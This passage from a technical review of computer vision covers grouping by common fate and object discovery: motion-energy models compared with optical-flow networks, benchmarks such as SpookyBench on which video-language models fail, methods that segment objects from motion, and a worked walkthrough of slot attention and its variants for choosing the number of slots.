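Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) compared this approach with 40 deep optical-flow models in *Object segmentation from common fate*. They used a motion-energy model that Simoncelli and Heeger had published in 1998 and fitted to recordings from MT, a brain area that processes motion. For each motion estimator, they trained a new segmentation network of the same design on 901 realistic computer-generated videos, each with one object moving in front of a moving background. They trained the networks with the true masks and left the motion estimators unchanged. They then tested each combination on 100 new videos and on random-dot versions with the same motion. None of the segmentation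 networks had seen random dots in training.

The score is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true masks share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 to 1. For each type of flow network, the table shows the version that scored best on ordinary videos.

| Motion estimator | Ordinary videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow | 0.885 | 0.381 |
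| FlowNet2 | 0.837 | 0.351 |
| PWC-Net | 0.729 | 0.347 |
| RAFT | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| FlowFormer++ | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GMA | 0.895 | 0.054 |

No flow model scored above 0.381 on random dots, and the two architectures that did best on ordinary videos were among the worst on dots. The motion-energy model uses nine frames at a time and the flow models use only two, but giving many of the flow models nine frames did not raise their scores to the motion-energy model's level. A more sophisticated segmentation network, trained elsewhere on flow from RAFT, scored only 0.026 on the dots.

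Tangemann and colleagues also trained the motion-energy model itself. Fine-tuning its filters raised the score on ordinary videos to 0.804 but lowered the random-dot score to 0.468. When they trained all of its adjustable layers from scratch, the random-dot score fell to 0.027. This network design can therefore represent a solution that works for dots, but training on ordinary videos did not produce it. This may be because motion and texture are correlated in ordinary videos, so a network can reduce its error without learning to measure motion separately from appearance.

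To compare the models with people, Tangemann and colleagues showed 12 observers one-second videos of a shape made of random dots moving across the screen, then asked which of two shapes they had seen. Each model chose the shape that overlapped more with its predicted mask. People did clearly better than every flow model, and the motion-energy model did about as well as the best participants. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, a model can match their scores without reproducing human motion perception perfectly.

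This experiment mainly tests motion estimation. All the segmentation networks learned from labelled masks that one region moves differently from the rest, but they failed on dots when the motion estimates were poor. A network can have a good rule for grouping by common fate and still miss the object because it can't measure the motion.

Tangemann and colleagues suggested combining motion energy with deep learning, ideally while keeping the accuracy of flow networks on ordinary videos. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (2026) examines one such model. One channel uses motion-energy filters, and the other learns to detect kinds of motion that those filters miss. Removing either channel made the model's responses to illusions much less like people's, although the model still measured real rotation accurately. This supports using two channels in models of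 human motion perception, but the test did not involve finding objects.

### SpookyBench

Video-language models, which answer questions about videos in words, do even worse at this kind of task. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a test made of 451 videos of black-and-white noise. In 210 of the videos, which hide words, one noise pattern scrolls inside the shapes of the letters and another scrolls in the opposite direction outside them. Another 184 hide object outlines in the same way. The other 57 show moving scenes, in which noise scrolls over surfaces within a certain range of depth and stays still elsewhere.

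Six people identified 98% of the hidden content. All 29 models in the results table scored 0%, whether asked directly or told to reason step by step. Accepting synonyms didn't change the result. The Qwen models often answered "clock" or "coffee cup" regardless of the video.

The videos contain the information, because an older optical-flow program can extract much of it. When Upadhyay and colleagues used such a program to draw the motion boundaries onto the frames, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 0% to 52% and GPT-4o's rose to 59%. Both still scored below 4% on the moving scenes. These models can often name a shape once its outline is visible, but they don't find the outline from the motion.

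Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' architecture. As evidence, they report that two video-language models still scored 0% after training on up to 1,100 such videos, and that two vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, stayed close to chance when trained to detect whether a video contained any hidden object. But the vision networks barely beat chance even on their own training videos, including when there were only 100, a number large networks can usually memorise. The training or the input may therefore have been at fault. The networks received frames of 256 by 256 pixels. If these were shrunk from the original 960-by-540 frames, much of the fine noise would have blurred into grey.

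SpookyBench's analysis of signal strength also seems to conflict with the zero scores. It reports that word detection is near 0% below a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 decibels and jumps to 85.7% above it, but doesn't name the model that achieved this. The benchmark's word videos average −39 decibels on the basic measure, so the zeros could be consistent with that threshold. But the videos average about 8 decibels, well above the threshold, on two other measures in the same analysis, which concern the consistency and contrast of the motion.

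The basic measure is hard to interpret because it divides a quantity based on movement by the variance in brightness of a still frame, so its value depends on the units. The noise uses brightness values of 0 and 255. Rescaling them to 0 and 1 would add 48 decibels and put the average word video at about +9 decibels. The threshold therefore can't show how close the models came to detecting the words, and the scores in the main results table are better evidence.

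The newest models in that table, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, date from 2025. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) found the same weakness in models from early 2026, using a similar test. The test has 600 short videos of words, objects and human actions, each with six possible answers, so guessing gives 16.7%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 19% and 20%, while people scored 99.6%. With the moving background removed, all three models read every word correctly.

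The comparison with people is not quite even, however, because Zhang and colleagues gave the models 10 frames per second in this version of the test, while people watched at 30. On SpookyBench, people's accuracy fell from 96% at 30 frames per second to 59% at 10 and 0% at one. Low frame rates could therefore explain part of the later models' difficulty, but they can't fully explain the failures on SpookyBench, where the four models tested at different frame rates scored 0% at every rate.

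### GenMatter

Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *GenMatter*, treat the problem as inference to hidden causes, much as Froyen and colleagues did for still patterns of dots. In their model, a scene consists of clusters, which are things that can move independently. Each cluster produces many particles, which are small blobs of matter, and each particle produces some of the moving points in the video. A particle's expected velocity depends on the motion of its cluster:

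particle velocity = t + (R − I)(particle position − cluster centre)

Here t is the cluster's movement in a straight line, R is its rotation, and I is the identity matrix, which means no rotation. Suppose a cluster moves right by 2 pixels per frame while turning anticlockwise by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). A particle 10 pixels to the right of the centre also moves up by about 1 pixel, and one 10 pixels to the left moves down by about 1. Their directions differ, so Wertheimer's version of common fate would not group them, but a single rigid motion explains both. The model also allows each particle some random deviation, so an object can bend.

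The program starts with a rough grouping of particles into clusters. It then repeatedly reassigns points to particles and particles to clusters, favouring assignments that fit both position and velocity, and updates the estimated motions. The result is a sample of plausible groupings, which can represent the kind of uncertainty people have about a scene.

Li and colleagues tested the model on 27 random-dot displays made from nine scenes. They asked 150 people whether a red dot and a green dot belonged to the same object, and ran the model 50 times on each display. The model's accuracy on each display closely followed people's (r² = 0.86). The correlation was much weaker for two versions without the cluster level (r² = 0.35 and 0.41) and for FlowSAM, a segmentation network that uses optical flow (r² = 0.04).

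The displays that people got wrong are especially informative, since any competent model should match people on easy ones. In one display, the object rotated quickly, and 90% of people and 86% of the model's runs correctly assigned the dots to different things. In another, the object slid slowly across the background, and 84% of people and 88% of the runs wrongly assigned the dots to the same thing. The common-cause assumption can explain this error, because measurement errors can hide a small difference between the object's motion and the background's, making a single cause a reasonable guess.

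The match doesn't establish that people use the same calculation. The test used only nine scenes, and the motion estimates for the dots came from a method that looks for sets of dots whose movements fit one shared transformation. That method may do some of the grouping before the main model starts.

GenMatter also did well on 140 videos of rotating objects with the same texture as their backgrounds. It scored 0.72 for overlap with the true mask, compared with 0.67 for FlowSAM. It estimated motion in these videos with RAFT, which had failed on Tangemann and colleagues' random dots. The same grouping method can therefore work on both dots and textured surfaces, but it needs a suitable way to measure motion in each.

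## Learning to find objects from moving video

Motion can teach a neural network which static cues to use, as it may do for people who gain sight late. A program estimates the optical flow in an unlabelled video and clusters neighbouring pixels that move alike. Each cluster becomes a rough mask, known as a pseudo-label because no person drew it. A second network then learns to reproduce the grouping from a single frame, without the flow. It has to rely on colour, texture and shape, so after training it can segment a photograph.

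Consistent mistakes in the pseudo-labels do more harm than random ones. Suppose the clustering sometimes misses a dog's tail and sometimes its ear, for no reason visible in the frame. The network can't predict which part will be missing, so it still learns to output something close to the whole dog. But if the clustering always includes the dog's shadow, the network will learn to include it too.

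The method works best when one whole object moves against a still background. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) lists three common complications: the camera moves, several things move at once, or an object's parts move by different amounts.

### Whole fish from partial views

*Unsupervised Object Learning via Common Fate* (Tangemann, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) used motion to learn what complete objects look like, including parts hidden in a given frame. Its dataset, Fishbowl, has 20,000 training videos of fish swimming in front of each other in an aquarium. Because the videos are computer-generated, each fish's true outline is available for testing.

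First, they tracked points through each video using optical flow and clustered the tracks that moved alike. The best version found 67% of the fish, but for only 42% of the fish did its mask overlap the true one by at least half. It assigned the missed fish to the background.

Next, Tangemann and colleagues cut out a box around each mask and trained an object model, a network that compresses the cropped image into 128 numbers and reconstructs the fish and its mask from them. The loss ignores pixels that belong to other fish. If a shark hides a fish's tail, the loss therefore doesn't penalize the model for drawing a tail there, and the model has learned from other examples that fish usually have one. In some versions, they also pasted a second fish over the input while still training the model to reconstruct the original.

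For fish that were at least half hidden, the model's masks overlapped the complete outlines by 0.71 on average, while a perfect mask of only the visible part would score 0.27. But over all fish, the model scored 0.83 and the perfect visible mask would score 0.92, because most fish were largely visible and the model's outlines were imprecise. Training on true masks raised the model's score for the fish that were at least half hidden to 0.78, so errors in motion segmentation lowered that score only moderately.

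A separate network learned the backgrounds. The scene model starts with a background and adds fish one at a time, each hiding whatever it covers. It can produce scenes with more fish than any training video contained.

This approach makes the strong causal assumption that a background and a set of separate objects produce the image, and that one object can change without altering the others. It measures only which points moved alike, so it can't learn about anything that stays still. The simplest version of the scene model also treats each fish's position as independent of the rest, which would be wrong for a school. Still, the motion step helped SPACE, an earlier system that learned objects and scenes together. SPACE had failed to find the fish, but its object model learned them much better from the motion masks.

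### Limbs, shadows and reflections

The parts of a swimming fish move more or less together, but a walking person's front foot may be still while the torso moves forward. A method that requires all parts of an object to move equally will split the person into pieces. Shadows and reflections cause the opposite error, because they move with an object but aren't part of it. *Bootstrapping Objectness from Videos by Relaxed Common Fate and Visual Grouping* (Lian, Wu and Yu, 2023) gives examples of both errors from earlier methods, which found only the torso of a street dancer and merged a swan with its reflection.

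The swan is the common cause of both moving white patches, but they are not one object. The dancer's single body produces all the motion, but its limbs can move differently from one another.

In Lian and colleagues' method, a network looks at one frame and sorts its pixels into four masks. For each mask, the method calculates a typical flow vector, roughly the average over the mask's pixels. Strict common fate would predict that every pixel moves by that amount. Relaxed common fate adds a small correction, called the residual, for each pixel:

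predicted flow = typical flow of the mask + residual

The loss is the difference between this prediction and the flow that the RAFT network estimates from the video. Suppose the dancer's torso moves right by 12 pixels and one foot by 17. Under the strict rule, putting both in one mask leaves an error of about 5 pixels at the foot, so the network can reduce its loss by moving the foot to another mask. A residual of 5 pixels at the foot lets one mask fit both. The residual can't exceed 10 pixels in any direction, so the still background, which would need a correction of 12, doesn't fit the dancer's mask.

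That limit can't separate a slower dancer from the background, so Lian and colleagues also start training with residuals close to zero, which favours simple explanations. When they raised the limit to 400 pixels, the score stayed at about 78% with these small starting values but fell to 1% with ordinary ones.

On DAVIS2016, a standard set of videos with prominent moving objects, the residual raised the average overlap with the true masks from 71.1% to 78.9%. A second stage, based on appearance, extended the masks to nearby pixels of similar colour, then compared image features from DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. The reflection's features are closer to the water's than to the swan's, so the method can remove it. This stage raised the overlap to 80.9%, compared with 73.9% for the best earlier method without extra processing.

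Allowing different speeds within an object therefore helps with limbs, but reflections have to be corrected using appearance. Appearance can also fail, as in one video where the method left out a cow's front legs, which matched the colour of the ground and did not move relative to it.

### When the camera moves

A moving camera produces optical flow even in a scene where nothing moves. Lian and colleagues estimated the camera's motion and subtracted it before training, but the score fell by one point.

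Later researchers treated the camera's motion as a source of information. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on driving videos this way in *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*. Li, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) published a longer paper with the same title and some of the same authors. It used more data, added a second round of training, and reported different models and results.

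Their geometric argument is easiest to see with a camera that slides sideways. A stationary point then shifts in the image by

shift = focal length × camera movement / depth

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves half a metre sideways, a signpost 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels in the image and a wall 50 metres away shifts by 10. The flow therefore jumps by 40 pixels at the edge of the post, although neither the post nor the wall moved. An object that moves by itself can produce a similar jump, so a sudden change in flow is a clue to an object's boundary whether the camera or the object moved.

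Motion boundaries don't always match object boundaries. If the camera only rotates, the shift doesn't depend on depth, so the post has no motion boundary. The bottom of the post is at the same depth as the pavement it stands on, so there is no motion boundary there either. An arm held in front of a chest creates a motion boundary within one person. Li and colleagues call motion boundaries a "practical, though not one-to-one, proxy" for object boundaries. They also correct the 2025 derivation, which omitted that flow depends on a pixel's position as well as its depth.

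For stationary things, this method groups by depth rather than by common fate. The camera's movement is the common cause of all the flow in a still street, and the post stands out only because it is closer. Raviv and Yepes (2026), in *Segmentation of Moving Objects During Camera Motion Using the OWL Function*, remove the effect of the camera's rotation, then calculate the direction in which each point moves relative to the camera. All stationary points share one direction whatever their depth, so the post and the wall form a single group. Their method misses some moving objects, such as a robot approaching in the next lane and heading exactly opposite to the camera, because they have the same relative direction as the street. Raviv and Yepes demonstrated the method in simulations that supplied exact motion measurements, so its accuracy on real video is unknown.

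### From flow clusters to image features

Both versions of *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* estimate flow from five frames at a time. They follow each pixel to the next frame and back, and discard it if it doesn't return close to where it started. They then pick a pixel and repeatedly add any neighbour whose flow differs by no more than 1.5 pixels, until no more qualify, and drop clusters of fewer than 100 pixels.

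Because the program compares only neighbours, it can group a road into one cluster even though the near end shifts much more than the far end. But for the same reason, it can merge a car with the road if the estimated flow is blurred along a short stretch of the car's edge.

The encoder gives each pixel of a single frame a vector of 64 numbers, scaled to length 1. Training samples 200 pixels and compares them in pairs. If d is the distance between two vectors, the loss for the pair is:

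- d² if both pixels are in the same foreground cluster
- (1 − d)² if they are in different clusters and d is less than 1, and 0 if d is larger
- 0 if both are in the background

Two pixels at a distance of 0.3 add 0.09 to the loss if they belong to the same moving car, and 0.49 if they belong to different cars. Training to reduce the loss therefore moves pixels of the same car closer together and pixels of different cars farther apart, even if the cars are identical.

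The program treats the largest cluster as background. This cluster often contains objects that the flow did not pick out, such as a distant parked car. If the loss pulled all background pixels together, the encoder would learn that the parked car is part of the road. The loss therefore ignores pairs of background pixels, so the encoder can still represent the parked car as it represents moving ones.

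Liang and colleagues obtained 48 million labelled frames from about 2,700 hours of driving video. Li and colleagues obtained 195 million from 7,163 hours of driving and web video. They then used the trained encoder to suggest masks that the clustering had missed, and kept a suggestion only if at least 40% of its outline and no more than 5% of its interior lay on an edge in flow speed. Speed doesn't include direction, so this check can't detect the boundary between two objects that pass each other at equal speeds. Adding the accepted masks expanded the set to 421 million frames.

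The labels are still sparse. In a sample of frames that both rounds had labelled, the average number of labelled objects per frame rose from 1.6 to 2.4. Together, the labels covered only 17% of the foreground marked by SAM 2, a segmentation model trained on human-corrected masks.

Both papers test whether the encoder's features help with other tasks, mainly on driving data, rather than scoring masks directly. The table compares Li and colleagues' motion-trained encoders with DINOv3, a recent encoder trained on the appearance of images. Each cell lists the motion-trained encoder's result first. Higher is better except for depth error.

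| Model size | Depth error | 3D object detection | 3D occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.044 / 0.052 | 50.8 / 47.2 | 38.5 / 36.7 |
| Base | 0.043 / 0.047 | 51.9 / 52.4 | 39.4 / 38.8 |
| Large | 0.042 / 0.044 | 52.9 / 56.4 | 40.0 / 41.0 |

Motion training did better on depth at every size, which makes sense because the flow from a moving camera contains information about depth. DINOv3 did better on the other two tasks at the largest size. The 2025 paper's encoders had outperformed older ones, including DINOv2, in most tests. These comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of motion, because the motion-trained encoders have a different architecture from DINO's and learned mostly from the kind of video used in the tests.

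The two kinds of training seem to teach different things. Adding DINOv2 features to the motion-trained ones reduced the depth error further, and the combination did better than DINOv2 plus features from ordinary supervised training. In Li and colleagues' example images, DINOv3's features mostly reflect an object's category, while the motion-trained features separate neighbouring objects of the same kind. A few images can't show how reliably the encoder separates such objects.

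### Objects that stay still

Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the masks themselves in *Seeing as Humans Do*. Their system, MoSA, has one motion segmenter for regions that move rigidly, such as a forearm, and another for the whole moving foreground, such as a person. Training on both kinds of mask avoids having to choose whether the forearm or the person is the real object. The segmenters learned from artificial videos of random shapes that each moved independently, so their training builds in the assumption that each shape's motion has a separate cause.

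MoSA produced 21 million masks from 10,000 hours of real video. Most of the masks cover only a small part of the frame. Jian and colleagues compared three ways to train on such masks, using 1,000 hours of video and the same encoder design. They measured average recall, the share of true objects matched by a predicted mask, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a match. A standard loss that treats everything outside the masks as background scored 3.8%, and a version with slot attention scored 8.2%. A pairwise loss, which compares patches inside a mask with the rest of the image but never compares two unlabelled patches, scored 28.3%. Recall reached 36.6% with ten times as much video and both segmenters.

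The finished system can outline individual roof tiles, which never move. Parallax from a moving camera may have provided masks for some stationary objects. For the rest, the system relies on still objects looking enough like moving ones, for instance by having clear edges and a fairly uniform surface.

MoSA and the original SAM, which was trained on a huge set of annotated masks, both had an average recall of 42.1% across seven datasets. But SAM found more whole objects (49.6% against 43.5% on the COCO dataset), while MoSA found more parts (52.7% against 28.3% on PartImageNet). Average recall doesn't directly penalise a model for proposing extra masks. When each model had to segment an object from a single click, SAM's most confident mask overlapped the true one by 52.1% and MoSA's by 41.6%.

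### Objects that always move together

Motion alone can't separate objects that move together, such as a horse and its rider. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by counting such objects as one. *Segmenting Moving Objects via an Object-Centric Layered Representation* (2022) introduced a version of a standard dataset in which a person and the motorbike they are riding count as one object. *A Detailed Rubric for Motion Segmentation* (2016) has the same rule for a horse and carriage. Another benchmark, described in *Moving Object Segmentation* (2024), leaves out videos with shared motion or stationary objects. A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a method can separate objects that move together.

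Jian and colleagues show one picture in which MoSA separates a rider from a horse. A network could learn to do this from other videos, where people walk and horses run without riders, but it would have no such evidence for separating a saddle that never leaves the horse.

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, simulate pushing things to see what moves, using a network trained to predict flow from a still image. They specify that one point moves, as if someone had poked it, and the network predicts how the rest of the scene would move. They also specify that the camera is still, because otherwise the network might predict that the whole scene shifts. They try eight directions, make three predictions for each, and keep the pixels that tend to move with the poke.

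The test used 500 images whose labels include only things that can move as a unit. When the models were given a point on each object, the method's masks overlapped the true masks by 0.68, compared with 0.62 for SAM 2. When the models had to find all the objects without points, SAM 2 scored 0.68 and the method scored 0.57.

The imagined pokes are predictions learned from watching videos, so they are weaker evidence about causes than real pushes would be. They also predict what would move together, which may be more than one object. When Venkatesh and colleagues poke the bottom of a stack, the method selects everything resting on it. That prediction is correct, but it takes another action, such as lifting the top item, to reveal that the stack is several objects.

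## How slot attention divides a scene

Most of the machine learning methods described so far get their first groupings from motion, but slot attention can learn from still images alone. It divides the features of an image among a few vectors, called slots, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and most object-centric learning since then builds on it.

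Three earlier systems had the same aim. Neural expectation maximization (2017) treated an image as a mixture of sources, as Froyen and colleagues did for dots, but used a neural network to describe what each source produces. MONet (2019) masks off one region of an image at a time, taking each new region from what remains, and a second network compresses and rebuilds each region. IODINE (2019) starts with a rough guess about every object, decodes the guesses into an image, and uses the differences from the original to revise them. It repeats this several times per image, which makes it slow. Slot attention also revises repeatedly, but it revises the slots before decoding, so it needs to decode only once.

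### The algorithm

First, an encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and adds information about position to each. These are the inputs to slot attention, which then works as follows:

1. Draw the starting slots at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns in training.
2. Multiply each input by two learned matrices to get a key, used for matching, and a value, which carries content. Multiply each slot by a third learned matrix to get a query.
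3. Score every input i against every slot j, where D is the length of the keys and queries:

   score(i, j) = key(i) · query(j) / √D

4. Turn the scores into shares with a softmax over the slots, so that each input's shares add up to 1:

   share(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (sum of e^score(i, m) over all slots m)

5. Divide each slot's shares by their total over all inputs, then use the results as weights in a mean of the values:

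   weight(i, j) = share(i, j) / (sum of share(n, j) over all inputs n)

   update(j) = sum of weight(i, j) × value(i) over all inputs i

6. Combine the old slot with its update, using a gated recurrent unit. This is a small network that has learned how much of the old vector to keep. A second small network then adds a correction.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 to 6 with new queries each time, and Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. It also rescales the inputs and slots to a standard mean and spread, which speeds up training.

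Step 4 is the main difference from standard transformer attention, which normalises over the inputs and so would let two slots both take all their content from the same patch. The softmax over slots makes them compete for each patch, because a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. When Locatello and colleagues normalised over the inputs instead, the results were much worse.

The random start matters because all slots use the same learned matrices. If two slots began with identical vectors, they would receive identical shares and updates in every round and would stay identical. Sharing the matrices also lets any slot represent any object and lets researchers add slots after training.

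### One round by hand

A small example leaves out the learned matrices, the rescaling, the division by √D and the recurrent update, so each slot becomes its weighted mean. It has four inputs and two slots, and the slots start at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1).

For the input (2, 0), the score is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.0 with slot 1 and 0.4 with slot 2. Slot 1's share is therefore e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.4), or about 0.83.

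| Input | Score with slot 1 | Score with slot 2 | Slot 1's share | Slot 1's share in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| (0, 2) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Slot 1's four shares add up to 2, so halving them gives the weights. The weighted mean of the inputs, about (1.43, 0.57), becomes the new slot 1. By symmetry, slot 2 moves to about (0.57, 1.43). Each slot is now closer to the pair of inputs it matched better, and the next round's shares are slightly sharper.

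In this simplified version, more rounds would never make the division decisive, as slot 1's shares of the first two inputs would level off at about 0.88 and 0.73. A trained network can divide the inputs more decisively because its matrices can stretch the vectors. If they tripled every score in the first round, those two shares would be 0.99 and 0.92.

### Clustering and mixtures

Slot attention closely resembles soft k-means, a standard clustering method. Soft k-means gives each data point a degree of membership in every cluster, moves each cluster's centre to the mean of the points weighted by their membership in that cluster, and repeats.

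Slot attention also resembles estimating a mixture of sources. Because the two starting slots in the example have equal lengths, the shares are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give for two equally common sources, each scattering points around its slot with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The first input has a 0.83 probability of coming from source 1. Moving each slot to its weighted mean is the usual way to update the estimated centres.

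The full algorithm isn't an exact mixture calculation, because the network learns both how to compare inputs with slots and how to update the slots. These learned parts greatly improve the results. When Locatello and colleagues reduced the method to a form of soft k-means, its adjusted Rand index (ARI) on simple rendered scenes fell from 98.8% to 75.5%. *Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (2026) compares slot attention to a two-level scheme, in which the slots adapt to each image while the rules for adapting them are learned from many images.

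Slot attention also leaves out the part of Froyen and colleagues' method that weighs one source against several. The researcher sets the number of slots in advance, so slot attention only computes how well each slot matches each patch.

Identical objects are a problem for any method of this kind. If two inputs have the same feature vector, every slot has the same share of both. Slot attention can separate two identical cars only if their features encode their positions or surroundings. Locatello and colleagues found that the adjusted Rand index (ARI) was significantly lower without position information. With position information, a version of the model trained to list objects' properties could handle a scene containing two identical, partly overlapping objects.

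### Where the pressure towards objects comes from

The decoder turns each slot into a full-size picture and a mask, without access to the other slots. At every pixel, a softmax makes the masks add up to 1, and the final image is the sum of the masked pictures:

pixel = sum of mask(j) × colour(j) over all slots j

Suppose at one pixel the slot for a dog predicts a brightness of 0.3 with a mask value of 0.9, and the slot for the lawn predicts 0.7 with a mask value of 0.1. The reconstructed brightness is the weighted sum, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The reconstruction loss only compares these sums with the original pixels, so it has no term for objects or causes.

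Competition between slots encourages the network to divide the image, but it doesn't favour any particular division, so the slots could just as well divide it into vertical stripes. A plausible reason the network divides it into objects instead is that objects take less information to describe. In a picture of a red ball above a blue cube, a slot that holds one object has to store one colour, one shape and one position. If the slots instead take the left and right halves of the picture, both have to store both colours and parts of both shapes. The decoder can't copy the red from one slot to the other, and each slot has limited space, so the network can usually reduce its error by putting features that predict each other in the same slot.

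The common-cause assumption could enter in this way without anyone programming it. The parts of a ball predict each other's colour because they belong to the same object, but the saving depends on the prediction, whatever its cause. If a saddle always appeared on a horse, storing the two together would also save space. If an object had several unrelated colours, keeping it whole would save less. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm itself does not distinguish between clustering objects, colours and regions of space, and that the training task has to drive it towards objects.

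One failed run fits this explanation. On images of Tetris-like blocks, one of five training runs divided the scenes into stripes, and its reconstruction error was much higher than usual. Dividing those images into objects gave a lower loss, but training did not always reach that solution.

The loss doesn't determine every part of the division, though. In most runs, the network spread a plain background evenly over all the slots. In one set of five runs with extra slots, one run gave the background its own slot instead.

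### The results in 2020

Locatello and colleagues tested the method on three sets of artificial images. CLEVR6 contains rendered scenes with up to six solids, such as cubes and spheres. Each Multi-dSprites image has up to five flat coloured shapes, and each Tetrominoes image has three blocks. The table gives the ARI in percent, leaving out the background.

| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
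|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Ordinary network in place of slot attention | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

Slot attention's Tetrominoes score excludes the run that produced stripes. On CLEVR6, slot attention matched IODINE's accuracy but trained in about a day instead of a week on the same number of processors. The network in the last row wrote its output directly into a fixed list of slots, with no competition between them, and its result shows that having several vectors isn't enough.

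After training on scenes with at most six objects, slot attention still did well on scenes with up to ten when it had 11 slots. It scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, so it didn't depend on colour there. It scored 69.4% on white shapes against black, where overlapping objects merge into one uniform region.

These images were very simple, and Locatello and colleagues expected the method to have trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures. DINOSAUR, a 2023 method that reconstructs a vision transformer's features instead of pixels, made slot attention much more useful for photographs.

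### How many slots?

A photograph may contain two objects or thirty, but in the original method the researcher chooses one number of slots for the whole training set. In *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) measured how much this choice matters. They tried 225 combinations of training and test slot numbers on CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects, and trained three models for each.

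To distinguish splitting from merging, they separate the ARI into two scores, precision and recall. Precision measures what share of the pixel pairs the model groups together belong together, and recall measures what share of the pairs that belong together the model finds. Both scores are corrected for chance. In the six-pixel picture of a dog and a fence, suppose a model divides the dog in two but keeps the fence whole. Its precision is 1 because every pair it groups is correct, but its recall is 0.55 because it misses two of the three dog pairs.

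Models trained with far too many slots had high precision and low recall, so they were splitting objects. With far too few, both scores fell because the models merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots after training could not fix either problem. But extra slots at test time did little harm to a model trained with about the right number. Zimmermann and colleagues found similar behaviour in two other slot-based models and on several other datasets.

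Dividing a dog between two slots makes sense if slots serve as storage capacity, because using both allows a more detailed reconstruction. Training only on reconstruction does not reward the network for leaving slots empty.

#### MetaSlot

*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes duplicate slots by comparing them with 512 prototypes built from the slots it produced on earlier images. It first runs ordinary slot attention and matches each slot to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps that prototype only once. The remaining prototypes become the starting slots for a second run. In this run, the model adds random noise to the features and reduces it to zero by the last round, which helps the slots settle into a better division.

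On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, replacing ordinary slot attention with MetaSlot raised the ARI over objects from 38.6% to 40.3% and the mean best overlap from 27.7% to 29.5%. Mean best overlap is the average intersection over union between each true object and the predicted mask that best overlaps it, so extra masks carry no direct penalty.

The prototypes seem to stand for kinds of things. In Liu and colleagues' examples, one corresponds to keyboards, another to umbrellas and another to people. The rule helps when two slots have each taken half of one train, because it removes one of them. But if two people stand side by side and their slots match the same prototype, it removes one of those slots too.

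#### QASA

Another approach, AdaSlot, adds a penalty to the loss for each slot in use, much as Froyen and colleagues' prior penalises extra groups. *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this penalty works against the reconstruction loss, which favours using more slots, and therefore selects slots by a separate rule.

The rule scores each slot by how much of its attention falls where it has the largest share:

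quality = the slot's total share of the inputs it wins / its total share of all inputs

In the worked example, slot 1 has the largest share of the first two inputs, at 0.83 and 0.69. Those shares add up to 1.52, and its shares of all four inputs add up to 2, so its quality is 1.52 / 2, or 0.76. A slot with all of two inputs and none of the others would score 1.

During training, QASA starts with many slots (33 for COCO) and adds them to a selected set in order of quality. It skips any slot with less than 30% of its attention on patches the set doesn't yet cover, and stops once the set covers 80% of the image. The decoder strongly suppresses the unselected slots. At test time, all the slots compete for each patch, and those that win no patches count as unused.

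With 33 slots and no selection, the mean best overlap on COCO was 25.5%. The complete rule raised it to 36.7%, slightly above the 35.0% of SPOT, a strong method with a fixed number of slots. But SPOT did slightly better on two sets of artificial scenes. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the number of objects varies less in such scenes, so a well-chosen fixed number of slots works better.

The quality score measures how decisively a region is assigned to a slot, so it doesn't distinguish a whole object from a part. A slot that covers exactly the front half of a dog also scores 1. Still, the gains on COCO suggest that slots with decisively assigned regions often correspond to objects.

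### Carrying slots through a video

If a model ran slot attention separately on each frame of a video, a dog might be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. Video models therefore start the first frame with random slots and each later frame with slots based on those from the frame before.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* that the later frames are much easier to divide, because their starting slots already describe the scene. They use three rounds of slot attention on the first frame and one on each later frame. They also train a small network to improve the first frame's starting slots. Their method reached an ARI of 44.1% on a dataset of YouTube videos, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method they tested.

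Carrying slots forward doesn't by itself make a model group things by common fate. A model that rebuilds each frame's appearance can keep a dog in the same slot because the dog looks much the same from frame to frame. SAVi, a 2022 video version of slot attention, rebuilt optical flow instead of the picture. This loss favors grouping by common fate, because when an object slides without turning, a slot can describe the flow of all the object's visible parts with a single velocity.

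#### Is prediction necessary?

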